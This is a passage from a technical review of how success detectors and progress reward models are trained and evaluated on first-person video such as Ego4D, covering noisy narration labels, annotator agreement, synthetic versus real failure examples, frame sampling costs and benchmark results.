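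The fixed guess in the PNR challenge also gives a rough measure of the misalignment. The guess is 45% of the way through an eight-second clip, at 3.6 seconds, and the narrator's timestamp is at 4.0, so narrators typically mark an action about 0.4 seconds after the change begins. Even after correcting for that lag, the timestamp is still about two-thirds of a second from the PNR frame on average. This estimate is favourable because annotators could only mark a PNR frame inside the clip, which limits the gap to four seconds.

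An error of two-thirds of a second is large for a detector whose "yes" and "no" may be one second apart, as in the invented clip, though it is small for finding an action in an hour of video. In *Learning Temporal Sentence Grounding From Narrated EgoVideos*, Flanagan, Damen and Wray (2023) tried to train a model to find the full time span of a sentence using only these rough timestamps. On Ego4D, the model's first choice was close enough for 5.7% of sentences, compared with 3.9% for an earlier method. The long videos and other factors also make the task hard, but the result doesn't suggest that precise boundaries can easily be recovered from narrations alone.

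*Learning Video Representations from Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the LaViLa model, used EgoVLP's windows and discarded narrations that were shorter than four words or that the narrator had tagged "#unsure". This left about four million pairs of text and video, with clips averaging one second. A one-second window around the ice cream narration would run from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds and show the scoop going in, but not the untouched tub or the full bowl. Clips like this can teach a model what scooping looks like, but they seldom show the result.

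*NaQ* (2023) applies the same kind of conversion to video search, which suits it better because a search query needs only the fact that an action took place, and narrations record that. It turns narrations into queries that train a model to find when something happened in a long video. The method randomly varies the inferred time windows, which should make the model less dependent on any one timestamp, and produces 850,000 training samples, 80 times as many as the hand-written set.

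The wording of narrations also adds noise to the labels. The survey of egocentric models lists inconsistent vocabulary between annotators and words that cover visually distinct actions, and gives "#C C puts it down" as a typical narration. As a success question, this becomes "Did the person successfully put it down?", which doesn't identify the object. Ego4D's standard vocabulary reduces the inconsistency by grouping verbs, but it puts "cut", "chop" and "slice" under one heading, even though a detector should count a chopped onion as a failure if the task was to slice it.

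Newer language models could fix some of this by describing the video from scratch. *EgoCaptioner* (2026), which writes detailed, timed descriptions of first-person video, ranks first among open models at matching human timelines of household activities. Three other models in that comparison scored zero on timing because they rarely produced timestamps that a program could read. Better captions would replace "it" with "the blue mug" and supply start and end times. They might also record failures, such as half the ice cream landing on the counter. But the evaluation doesn't test whether the captions report outcomes correctly, and a detector trained on them would learn the captioner's mistakes.

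### How far annotators agree

*Ego4D* does not report how closely two annotators would agree on a PRE, PNR or POST frame. Its teams also kept the two narrators' sentences separate instead of reconciling them. The nearest evidence on agreement comes from datasets in which annotators mark when each step of a procedure starts and ends.

For *ENIGMA-360*, Ragusa, Leonardi and colleagues (2026) filmed 33 people repairing electrical boards in an industrial laboratory. A second annotator relabelled 26 of the videos. The two annotators agreed on which step was taking place with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The overlap between their time spans, measured as the time both included divided by the time either included, was 0.90. For a step of average length, just under eight seconds, that is a disagreement of about 0.8 seconds.

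That agreement is unusually good, and Ragusa and colleagues mostly credit the equipment. Participants wore a headset that read out each instruction and logged when they asked for the next one. Annotators used the log to get a start time for each step, refined it, and then worked out when the step ended. For comparison, Ragusa and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.572 for Assembly101, a dataset of people assembling toys, and an overlap of 0.60 to 0.75 as typical for ordinary action datasets. With an overlap in that range, two annotators would differ by two or three seconds on an eight-second step. Ego4D's wearers had no headset giving them instructions, so its annotators probably worked in conditions closer to those of these other datasets, although marking one frame in a short clip is easier than dividing up a long video.

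In ENIGMA-360, annotators disagreed mostly about when an action ends, for example when a hand slowly draws back after tightening a screw. Annotators can place the start of a change more reliably than its completion, which helps explain why the PNR frame is an attractive label despite its flaws. However, a success detector has to detect the completion.

### What better labels would cost

One alternative is to write down the steps of a task in advance, along with what counts as finishing each one. Some of the 68 steps in ENIGMA-360 come close to this. "Adjusts voltage knob to 5V" and "Adjusts current knob until LED on" each include a condition that could be checked on video if the display is visible, but "Randomly rotates the position knob" does not. The annotations give each step's start and end times but not whether it succeeded, so someone would still have to check that the display read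 five volts. The larger drawback is that industrial experts had to help design the procedures and participants had to follow them, which rules out in-the-wild video. With Ego4D, a developer can only choose the steps afterwards, as the Goal-Step annotators did, and then guess at the wearer's standard for each.

Descriptions of the scene before and after an action don't require a script. For the ice cream, they might be "the bowl is empty" and "there is a ball of ice cream in the bowl". A detector would have to confirm that the first was true early in the clip and the second at the end, so it wouldn't give credit for a bowl that was already full. The method used to reach the end state doesn't matter, which suits a detector meant to judge both hands and grippers. Ego4D's annotators provided part of what is needed by marking the objects in all three frames and choosing a type for each change,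 such as "remove" or "burn".

Rodin and colleagues' work indicates how much effort going further would take. For each action, three annotators listed the objects and how they related to one another. Other annotators then settled disagreements by answering up to four questions, including some about the state of the scene, such as whether the bowl had flour in it. That is manageable for 221 clips but would take a lot of labour for the whole collection. A language model could draft the descriptions with much less human effort, and people could check a sample. Neither approach helps with the lost key or the ladder, where the scene may look the same before and after.

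The most direct option is to have people watch the clips and judge success, as the raters did for the simulated house. Ego4D's training set for the PNR challenge has 20,041 clips that already have a PNR frame. If three raters each spent 30 seconds on every clip, the job would take only about 500 hours, compared with the more than 250,000 hours that annotators spent on Ego4D as a whole. The raters would catch the dropped plates and the stuck scoops, but they would still have to guess what the wearer wanted, so they would probably agree less often than raters who had a written instruction. Most of their answers would be "yes", because people rarely fail at serving ice cream in their own kitchens.

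## Finding or making examples of failure

A detector that trains almost entirely on successes can get nearly every example right by always answering "yes". This problem, called success-only bias, is hard to avoid with everyday video because people seldom fail at familiar tasks and usually correct their failures within seconds. Someone who drops a scoop of ice cream on the counter picks it up or takes another. An eight-second clip can then contain both the failure and the success, and a rater who judges it by its ending will answer "yes".

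The narrations are little help in finding failures. Searching them for words such as "drops" and "spills" would turn up some accidents, but a narrator who sees someone struggling with a jar will probably write that the person twists the lid, whether or not it comes off. Li and colleagues, who built the mismatched Ego4D clips for *Mistake Attribution*, count Ego4D among the large collections that have no mistakes of their own to learn from.

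Robot laboratories have the same shortage. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a dataset of robot recordings with every error marked. In one part, human operators steered a robot through 1,953 episodes of moving, flipping and pushing parcels. Annotators found 18 intervals of error, totalling 461 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is about 15 seconds of error in more than seven hours of video.

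If Ego4D's wearers failed as rarely as these robot operators, the 20,041 training clips with a PNR frame would contain about 185 failures. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, since cooking at home differs from steering a robot. Someone would have to watch all the clips to find the failures.

The other part of ReSTEP, in which the robot scans medicine bottles and puts them in a basket, has many more errors. Operators made a mistake in 66 of 959 episodes (7%). In another 244 episodes, a learned policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in when it needed correcting, and 179 of those (73%) contain a mistake. A half-trained policy is evidently a good source of failures. The nearest human equivalent is a beginner, but people in their own kitchens do few things that are new to them.

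Even these mistakes are temporary, because every episode in ReSTEP ends with the task complete. A progress model can learn from the recordings that a dropped bottle is a setback, but they include no failed attempts.

### "Not yet done" and "tried and failed"

SuccessVQA's negatives on Ego4D show people who are about to act, such as the camera wearer in the ice cream clip with the scoop still above the tub. Suppose instead that the wearer digs out a ball, drops it on the counter at 5.0 seconds and puts the scoop down. The bowl is empty in both cases, so the answer to "Did the person successfully put a scoop of ice cream in the bowl?" should be "no" for both.

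The failed attempt looks mostly like the successful one. The scoop has gone into the tub, the ice cream has a hollow in it, and the hands have finished the movement and come to rest. A detector that has learned only to tell "before" from "after" can rely on any of these signs, and all of them suggest success. Only the empty bowl shows that the attempt failed, and SuccessVQA's training does not require the detector to check it, because the "yes" labels start at the PNR frame.

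In the worst case, a detector would check only whether an attempt had taken place. It would score 100% on pairs of clips from before and after an action, yet accept every failed attempt. The 62% score on Ego4D therefore doesn't measure how often the detector that achieved it would accept a failure. This error rate matters in training because a robot that is still learning fails far more often than a person serving ice cream, and policies tend to exploit whatever a reward model wrongly accepts.

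"Not yet done" examples have some use. They train the detector not to treat a visible scoop and tub as proof that ice cream has been served, and they closely match one real type of robot failure, in which the arm stops above the object without touching it.

### Making failures out of successes

Since real failures are rare, developers usually make negative examples from successful recordings. The table shows four methods applied to the ice cream clip, in which the ball reaches the bowl by 5.4 seconds.

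| Method | What the model sees | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting before completion | 0.0–4.5 s, ending with the ball on the scoop | Put a scoop of ice cream in the bowl | Not complete |
| Mismatched instruction | The whole clip | Fold the cloth | No success |
| Reversed video | 0.0–4.5 s, then backwards to 3.0 s | Put a scoop of ice cream in the bowl | Progress rises to 83%, then falls to 56% |
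| Counterfactual instruction | The whole clip | Put two scoops of ice cream in the bowl | Partly complete |

**Cutting a successful clip before completion** creates a failure example that trains the detector to require the finished result. If a clip of someone scooping ice cream is cut just after the scoop breaks the surface, a detector that accepts any contact with the ice cream will wrongly label it a success. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model that scores robot episodes from 1 to 5. It cut successful recordings at fixed fractions of their length and used a VLM to discard any clip whose score didn't fit a written rubric.

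A detector can take a shortcut by judging clips by how they end. A cut clip often stops mid-movement, while a complete one tends to show the hands withdrawing. A detector that relies on this difference will mistake a clip for a success if the wearer drops the ball and then calmly puts down the scoop. Developers can weaken the cue by ending some successful clips when the ball lands and choosing some negatives that end during a pause.

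**Mismatched instructions** require almost no effort to make, and they force the model to take the task into account. But the model can reject "fold the cloth" for the ice cream clip by detecting that there is no cloth, without assessing the outcome.

Li and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use in Ego4D-M, their set of mismatched Ego4D clips. Their program splits each description into a verb and an object, then pairs it with clips that differ in the verb, the object or both. The ice cream clip might be paired with "scoop the rice" or "cover the ice cream", so a model has to check both words. People also pick up the wrong thing in real life, and Li and colleagues report a human study to support the realism of their samples. But the person in a mismatched clip did what they meant to do, and did it competently. The review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025)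 accordingly distinguishes Ego4D-M from datasets of staged or naturally occurring errors.

**Reversed video** comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, who trained a progress model for robots. Their method plays a successful demonstration up to a random frame *i* and then runs some of it backwards. If the full demonstration has *T* frames, the targets are

*t* ÷ *T* for frame *t* on the way forward, and (*i* − *j*) ÷ *T* for the *j*th frame on the way back.

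In one example, a video shows a robot grasping a cup and then runs backwards, so the robot seems to drop it. From this the model learns that progress can fall, which ordinary demonstrations would never show.

Playing a clip backwards to make an example of failure works best when the action is reversible. Taking a cup off a shelf looks, in reverse, much like putting it back. But many of the changes marked in Ego4D can't be undone. In a reversed clip of someone scooping ice cream, the ball flattens into the tub and the hollow closes over it, and a sliced onion would join itself together again, neither of which looks like a real failure. Even the reversed cup clip differs from a real drop, because a falling cup speeds up and may bounce, while a lift played backwards is slow and smooth.

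The *ReWiND* paper acknowledges in a footnote that some reversed sequences are physically implausible, and argues that they should do no harm because the model will never have to score such sequences in use. That is a reasonable point, but the model could also learn to lower its score only when it detects the unnatural motion. It would then keep its score high when a ball of ice cream really fell on the counter. Wang and colleagues similarly object that reversed video doesn't necessarily capture how real mistakes and recoveries unfold.

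*RoboReward* makes examples of failure mainly through **counterfactual instructions**. A VLM describes a successful video in detail, and a language model writes new commands that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all. A final check rejects commands that don't suit the video or the score. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress on placing the pepper on a shelf, and as no success at cleaning the pot.

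Because the new command concerns objects in the scene, the model has to compare the outcome with the details of the request. This is closer to real success detection than the other three methods are. The remaining shortcut is in the text. A command invented by a language model may be oddly worded or describe an unusual task, and it may appear in training only with low scores. The detector could then learn to give strange commands low scores regardless of the video. Li and colleagues' mismatched instructions are less prone to this problem because each one describes another clip in which the person carried it out.

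None of the four methods produces an example of a physical failure such as a ball of ice cream landing on the counter. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues accept that altering examples of success reduces the bias of success-only data, but warn that implausible alterations can introduce artefacts for a policy to exploit.

### Whether synthetic failures help with real ones

Lee and colleagues measured how much their synthetic negatives contributed by training a four-billion-parameter model on three versions of their data mixture. They sampled episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of about a million robot demonstrations, and treated every sampled episode as a success. They also used data from RoboArena, in which people set tasks for competing robot policies and score the attempts, including many real failures. The table gives the average error on the 1-to-5 scale,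 so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Synthetic negatives cut the error on the whole benchmark by more than 40%, but made almost no difference on RoboArena, the part with natural failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures are too narrow on their own, because they all come from one type of robot, and that the synthetic ones cover many more scenes and robots.

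The rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations, plus negatives that the same cutting and relabelling process produced, so a model could instead do well by learning what this process's negatives look like. That is possible even though people checked the test labels and the tasks differ from those in training. Testing on natural failures from other types of robot would settle the question. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that synthetic negatives teach a model to judge other synthetic negatives, but only weak evidence that they help with real failures.

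The experiment also can't show how a model would do with synthetic negatives alone, because all three versions trained on RoboArena's real failures. A developer working only with Ego4D would have no comparable set of real failures.

### Real errors in first-person video

Several research groups have recorded video from head cameras worn by people as they made mistakes. For *Mistake Attribution*, Li and colleagues counted the short segments in each dataset that contain a mistake.

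| Dataset | Activity | How the errors arose | Mistakes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | Cooking | Apparently deliberate | 599 | 11 |
| Assembly101 | Assembling toy vehicles | Spontaneous | 707 | 53 |
| CaptainCook4D | Cooking | Deliberate | 1,964 | 8 |
| HoloAssist | Hands-on tasks with a live instructor | Spontaneous | 7,562 | 222 |

In *CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023), participants cooked in real kitchens, following the recipe in some recordings and departing from it and introducing errors in others. The dataset has 384 recordings of 24 recipes, totalling 94.5 hours. Assembly101's participants had no fixed instructions, so their mistakes and corrections came about naturally. In HoloAssist, a person wearing a headset carries out a task while an instructor watches the video and talks them through it.

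*EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li et al., 2026) turns a sample of this material into a test for VLMs. It combines steps from CaptainCook4D and Assembly101 with others from EgoOops, which covers handicrafts and simple science experiments, and Epic-Tent, in which people pitch a tent. The multiple-choice part has 1,857 steps, 547 of which contain an error. The model receives the full procedure and must decide whether a given step went wrong. If it did, the model must also choose the type of error from eight options, such as a wrong object or an omission.

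People achieved an F1 score of 73.1, while the best model, GPT-4o, reached 20.8. F1 combines precision (the share of reported errors that are correct) and recall (the share of real errors found). GPT-4o's precision was 17.5% and its recall 25.6%, compared with 82.6% and 65.5% for people. Because the test also asks for the type of error, low scores partly reflect errors that models detected but misclassified.

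Accuracy is misleading here because 1,310 of the 1,857 steps are correct, and a program that approved every step would score 70.5%. The most accurate model, EgoGPT, which is tuned on first-person video, scored 66.4%. It approved 94% of the correct steps but flagged only 2.5% of the errors, so as a success detector it would let almost every mistake through. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, flagged as many as 97.4% of the errors, but it then approved only 5.8% of the correct steps, so it would reject nearly everything.

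Giving the models up to 32 frames instead of eight did not consistently improve their results. The test does not include the leading models of 2026, which would probably do better, though matching people would take a large improvement.

### How far instructed tasks resemble daily life

CaptainCook4D defines an error as a departure from the recipe. The recipe provides a statement of intent, which Ego4D's footage lacks. A detector trained with recipes therefore does not learn to judge cooks who have not stated a plan. Someone at home who leaves out the salt, for example, may simply prefer the dish that way.

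Some of the errors can also be recognized only in the context of a whole procedure. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) presents a method for finding mistakes in how people carry out individual steps. Its evaluation excludes two of CaptainCook4D's seven error types, missing steps and steps in the wrong order, because they concern the sequence of steps. A success detector that judges one action at a time would have the same reason to leave them out, since a clip of someone correctly frying an onion doesn't show that they should have added garlic first.

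The remaining errors, such as spills or wrong quantities, are more useful, but it matters whether participants staged them. Li and colleagues argue that staged mistakes look different from real ones and bias the data. Someone who spills flour on purpose expects it, and may not flinch or reach for a cloth. A detector could learn to recognise the acting as much as the spill. Waiting for natural mistakes avoids this problem, but Li and colleagues point out that it becomes less efficient as participants improve with practice.

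HoloAssist is probably the best of these datasets for training, since its errors are spontaneous and the most numerous. But most of them are made by people being taught a task, and a beginner's error, such as connecting a part the wrong way round, may have little in common with the error a practised cook makes when distracted. The datasets also cover far fewer settings than Ego4D. CaptainCook4D has eight participants in ten kitchens, and Assembly101 has a single location.

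These differences matter less for testing. A ball of ice cream on the counter looks much the same whether or not the cook was following a recipe. If a detector trained on Ego4D classified most of the spills and wrong quantities in CaptainCook4D as successes, that would be a strong reason not to trust it on unstaged footage. Passing the test would be weaker evidence in its favour, because everyday failures are more varied and the wearer's standard for success is unknown.

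### What real failures add to a reward model

The most direct argument for collecting failures comes from robotics. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that reward models score behaviour too highly because their training data contains too little bad behaviour. They tested three models on 723 RoboArena tasks. Each task has two to six executions that start from similar positions, and a person has scored each execution from 0 to 100.

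One of the models is ReWiND, retrained on Open X-Embodiment. Another, GVL, uses a general-purpose VLM, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. The last, Dopamine, is a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress. For every pair of executions that the human scored differently, Tian and colleagues checked whether the model ranked them in the same order as the human. Guessing would match the human's order half the time.

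On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with the human on 72 to 77% of pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for reorienting objects, and between 52 and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Tian and colleagues also filmed a robot that had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. When a robot in RoboArena poured nuts partly outside a plate, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts spilled.

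These results show over-generous scoring, but the decline from pick-and-place to tool use has other possible causes. Tool use is harder to see, and examples of it, including successful ones, are probably rarer in the training data. Tian and colleagues' method of adding up every frame's score may also contribute, since it can favour an execution that lasts longer.

They then tested their explanation more directly by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures, such as the robot grasping the right object but not releasing it, made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, where failures tend to be obvious, but didn't help with tool use. Accuracy on tool use and pouring improved only when each failure video also came with a score for every frame, and then by about 10%.

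Tian and colleagues generated those scores with GVL. They had it score each pair of executions ten times, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human had, and used the scores for the worse execution as the example. The gain on tool use therefore depended on human preferences as well as failure footage. For Ego4D, this suggests that a collection of failed clips would be more useful if annotators also marked when each attempt went wrong and how badly.

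The test covers only GVL, and it adds examples to a prompt without training on them. The failure descriptions come from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to tasks with no recorded failures. The test also didn't compare these descriptions with extra videos of successes, which might have helped by showing the model more of the task. Only 47 tasks involve tool use. If each had just two executions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% would be about 14 points. All the tests are of robots, mostly working at tables, so it is unclear whether the result holds for video of people at home.

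Tian and colleagues argue that even if VLMs have already seen plenty of accidents in their web training data, that footage rarely shows robots and carries no human judgement of how serious each mistake is. The scarcity of robots matters less for first-person human video, which is closer to what people post online.

Another objection is that failure data would be unnecessary if a model could estimate its own uncertainty. One answer, which also applies to Ego4D, is that a developer who has only successes can't measure how often the model mistakes failures for successes, and so can't tell whether its confidence is justified. Measuring this takes far fewer examples than training does. If ReSTEP's error rate held for Ego4D's PNR clips, they would include about 185 failures, enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about seven percentage points.

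## When the clip does not show enough to judge the outcome

Training a detector on more examples of failure won't help it judge a clip that doesn't show how the attempt ended. Suppose someone screws the lid onto a jar and puts the jar in the fridge, with a hand covering the lid throughout. The clip could look the same whether the lid caught the thread or went on crooked.

This limits accuracy however well the detector is trained. Suppose a share *h* of the clips in a test hide the outcome, with the same share among successes and failures, and a perfect detector gets all the others right. It can only guess on the hidden ones, so its expected balanced accuracy is

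100% − *h* ÷ 2

If one clip in five does not show the outcome, a model has to guess on those clips, and the highest accuracy it can expect is 90%. Flamingo scored 62% on unseen Ego4D videos. For that to be the highest expected accuracy, 76% of the clips would have to leave out the outcome. This is unlikely, because annotators had found a visible change in the footage behind each pair of clips. However, they could play the video back and forth, while Flamingo received only one frame per second.

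### Hidden, too brief or already over

The jam jar is an example of a missing view. In first-person video, hands often work between the camera and the object, so they tend to cover it just when the outcome would be visible. The camera also turns with the head. If a cook turns the dial on a gas hob and looks round for the oil, the video does not show whether the flame lit.

Other changes are in view but too small or too brief to show up in the frames the model receives. When someone pushes a cupboard door shut, the door either latches or rests against the cupboard unlatched. The two results differ by a few millimetres, and the closing takes less than half a second.

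Sometimes whether the task succeeded depends on what happened before the clip. If the task is to put the scissors back in the drawer they came from, the last frame may clearly show them in a drawer, but not whether it is the right one. Similarly, a clip of someone adding a fourth spoonful of sugar looks much like a clip of them adding the third.

More frames might settle the question about the cupboard, but they wouldn't show the jar lid or identify the drawer. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of evidence is missing before collecting more.

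### What one frame per second misses

Suppose the cupboard catch takes 0.4 seconds to close. Du and colleagues used one frame per second, and at that rate a frame falls within those 0.4 seconds in only 40% of clips. A single frame of a nearly shut door doesn't show whether the door is moving. The detector needs five frames per second to guarantee two frames during the movement.

The table applies this to a seven-second clip. The last two columns give the computing cost relative to one frame per second.

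| Frames per second | Frames during the 0.4 s | Frames in the clip | Encoding the images | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 8 | 1× | 1× |
| 2.5 | 1 | 18 | 2.3× | 5× |
| 5 | 2 | 36 | 4.5× | 20× |
| 10 | 4 | 71 | 8.9× | 79× |

The compute needed for encoding grows in proportion to the number of frames. The compute needed for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each piece of its input with every other piece, grows with the square of that number. Many models compress the frames first to reduce the amount needed.

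Sampling densely only where something is happening uses fewer frames. One frame per second for the whole clip, plus ten during the second when the hand pushes the door, comes to about 17 frames. Many fast changes don't need dense sampling because they leave a visible result. If a glass falls and breaks, one clear frame of the pieces is enough.

Small details can also require many more pixels. If the catch has to appear four times as wide and high, enlarging the whole frame multiplies the number of pixels by 16. Cropping a region a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, then enlarging it to the normal input size, shows the same detail with only one extra image per frame. Adding eight crops to eight frames doubles the compute needed for encoding and quadruples the compute needed for attention. The crop has to come from the original video, because enlarging a shrunken frame adds no detail.

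### Objects and actions

Models also misread clips that do show enough, and they make more mistakes about actions than about objects. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?* with EgoHOIBench, a test built from 29,651 clips in Ego4D's validation set. For each clip's narration, a language model wrote ten false versions with a different verb and ten with a different noun. A video model must pick the true sentence from 11 candidates, once for the verb and once for the noun, so guessing scores 9% on each. To make the test easy, the researchers instructed the language model to choose words with clearly different meanings and used a filter to remove synonyms.

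LaViLa, the model trained on Ego4D narrations and generated captions, chose the right noun 74.33% of the time but the right verb only 46.61%. Two other models trained on Ego4D also did better on nouns than on verbs.

| Model | Writer of the false sentences | Verb | Noun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoVLPv2 | LLaMA-3-8B | 36.1% | 63.4% | 26.4% |
| EgoVLP | LLaMA-3-8B | 40.3% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
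| LaViLa | LLaMA-3-8B | 46.6% | 74.3% | 36.9% |
| LaViLa, retrained | LLaMA-3-8B | 80.6% | 75.3% | 63.2% |
| LaViLa | GPT-4o | 45.2% | 72.8% | 38.2% |
| LaViLa, retrained | GPT-4o | 54.0% | 73.7% | 44.6% |

A success detector can't rely on nouns, because the same scoop, tub and bowl appear before and after someone serves the ice cream. Xu and colleagues attribute models' reliance on nouns to the training method, which pairs each clip with its own caption and uses captions from other clips as wrong answers. A model can then choose correctly between "cut grass" and "pick apple" just by recognising the grass.

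Xu and colleagues retrained LaViLa with false captions that differed from the true ones by a single word, and its verb accuracy on EgoHOIBench rose by 34 points. But LLaMA-3-8B had written the false captions for both training and testing, and the gain shrank to nine points when GPT-4o wrote the test captions. They also retrained only the text half of EgoVLP, leaving its video processing unchanged. Its score for getting both the verb and the noun right doubled to 60%, while its performance at matching text to kitchen videos fell by more than half. Much of the improvement on EgoHOIBench therefore probably comes from recognising how LLaMA writes false captions.

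There don't appear to be published EgoHOIBench scores for newer general-purpose models. On *EgoActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.4 for verbs and 74.5 for objects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4 and 65.3. Human experts scored 91 on both. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so we can't say how much the gap has narrowed, but verbs are still harder than objects for these models, though not for the human experts.

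People don't always agree on the verb either. Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, asked 18 people to choose the verb for short kitchen clips from ten options. They were right 73.6% of the time, even though they were told what the object was. Accuracy fell to 63.9% when software painted the object out of the video, and to 70.5% when it painted out the hands. With so few participants, the second drop could be chance.

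The human participants relied mainly on the object. Tateno and colleagues report that models trained only on first-person video relied more on the hands than models also trained on plenty of other footage. Relying on the hands is a weakness in a success detector, because they often move in much the same way whether or not the attempt works.

### Questions about tools

EgoTools-Bench, introduced in *EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to judging outcomes. It has 1,000 questions about people using tools, mostly in kitchens. The questions cover why someone chose a tool and what it achieved, what is directly visible, the order of the steps, and the positions of hands, tools and objects. The footage for a question averages 4.2 minutes. Each question has eight options, so guessing scores 12.5%.

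Human experts scored 83.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9%, and open models with no training on EgoTools footage scored between 37% and 51%. Gemini did worst on questions about what is directly visible, such as which tool is touching which object or what state the object is in. It answered 51.7% of these correctly, compared with 85.2% for people.

The human score doesn't prove that the models had enough evidence. People could replay the video and hear the sound, while most of the open models received 64 silent frames, about one every four seconds. At that rate, a frame would show the cupboard latch closing in about one clip in ten.

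Tian and colleagues also varied the input to one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Input | All questions | Directly visible facts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 frames in order | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| The same frames, shuffled | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| The middle frame only | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| No video | 42.7% | 36.1% |

The model scored 42.7% when given only the text of the questions and options, and increasing the number of frames from one to 64 raised its score by less than five points. Either most of the answers are visible in a single frame, or the model makes poor use of the additional frames. The human score suggests that the model uses them poorly, although replay and sound probably account for part of the difference between the human and model scores.

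The training results suggest the same thing. Fine-tuning on other EgoTools videos raised the model's score on directly visible facts from 45.9% to 59.7% in the standard version of the test, even though the visual layers were frozen. The visual features may have contained evidence that the model hadn't been using, or the model may have learned which answers are common in this kind of footage. However, its score on spatial questions fell by 11 points.

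### Telling a model which step it is on

For events before the clip, the best evidence comes from robot video. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested progress models on 120 recordings of tasks where progress can't be judged from a single frame. In one task, a robot moves each red block to a green mat and back to where it came from, one at a time. A block on the mat looks much the same on the first trip and the third. In another, the robot presses the same button eight times.

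If two frames look identical but have true progress values *p* and *q*, a model that judges one frame at a time must give both the same score. When the frames are equally common, its average error is at least

|*p* − *q*| ÷ 2

For frames at 20% and 80%, the limit is 30 points. Giving the model earlier frames removes this limit in principle, but the models that read the whole history still made large errors. One gave nearly the same score after every button press.

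Zhang and colleagues then ran five progress models twice on the same recordings, first with the instruction for the whole task and then with only the instruction for the current subtask. In the second run, they also placed each subtask at its true position on the overall scale. The models' average errors were 15.6 to 31.0 points in the first run and 3.4 to 6.7 points in the second, a reduction of 77 to 82%.

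The recordings average 4.6 subtasks, so knowing the current one narrows the answer to a range of about 22 points. If progress within each subtask is steady, a program that always answered "halfway through this step" would be off by about 5.4 points. Four of the five models did better than that, but the best was only about two points ahead. The result shows that the models lacked information about their place in the task, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge progress within a single step. When each estimate instead started from where the model had ended the previous subtask, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%.

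In both versions, the researchers wrote the subtask instructions and set every boundary by hand. Unstaged video comes without such boundaries. A cook may put the rice on halfway through chopping an onion, answer the door and come back to the rice first. Annotators added step boundaries to part of Ego4D for *Ego4D Goal-Step*, but new footage will not have them.

ProgressCompass is designed to replace this manual work with general-purpose VLMs. One VLM identifies the current step from the frames and describes what should be visible once it is complete. An existing progress model scores the step, and another VLM checks whether the expected result has appeared before the system moves on. This reduced the progress model's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining it.

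When the checking model didn't receive the description of the expected result, the error at the end of each subtask doubled from 8.6 to 17.2 points, and the number of recordings in which the system got stuck on a step rose from 7 to 40. "Is the block on the left-hand mat?" is apparently easier to answer than "Is this step finished?" This part of the method should also suit household video, where the question might be "Is there a ball of ice cream in the bowl?" But the system starts from a written instruction for the whole task, which Ego4D's camera wearers never gave.

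### Getting more evidence into the clip

**Hand and object crops** help when a detail is visible but small. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* cites a method that steadies the picture around the hands, which improved recognition of steps in skilled activities by 17%. But a crop around the hands can't show what they cover, and it may leave out the result. For example, a crop that follows a scoop may exclude the bowl. Tateno and colleagues instead hid either the hands or the object during training and made the model reconstruct the missing part from the rest. They report better recognition of both object states and actions.

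To see whether such methods help with covered objects, a developer could group test clips by the share of the object that hands or other things cover. *Egocentric Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2025) groups the examples in its benchmark, Ego-HOIBench, this way.

**Before-and-after pairs** can help when an obstruction is brief. The hand hides the jar lid while it turns, but a frame from after the hand lets go may show the lid sitting straight. Ego4D's PRE and POST frames suit this method because annotators chose frames with the relevant objects fully visible. In new footage, a program would have to find the last clear view before the hands arrive and the first one after they leave. The method would still fail for the cupboard catch if a latched door and an unlatched one look the same. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues write that comparing neighbouring moments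 can miss longer dependencies, and that small errors build up when a system chains many comparisons. Two of the five models in the ProgressCompass test work by comparison, and without the current subtask they were off by 15.6 and 24.4 points.

**Memory of earlier footage** is the only one of these remedies that addresses the scissors example. Models have become much better at answering questions about long first-person videos. On EgoSchema, which tests this skill, the original models scored below 33%, while Qwen3-VL-8B now scores 69.0%, close to the human score of 76%. But that model gained little from extra frames on EgoTools-Bench, so supplying more footage may not be enough. A short written record, such as "took the scissors from the left drawer", would give the detector the relevant fact directly, but the system would have to choose what to record before it knew the question.

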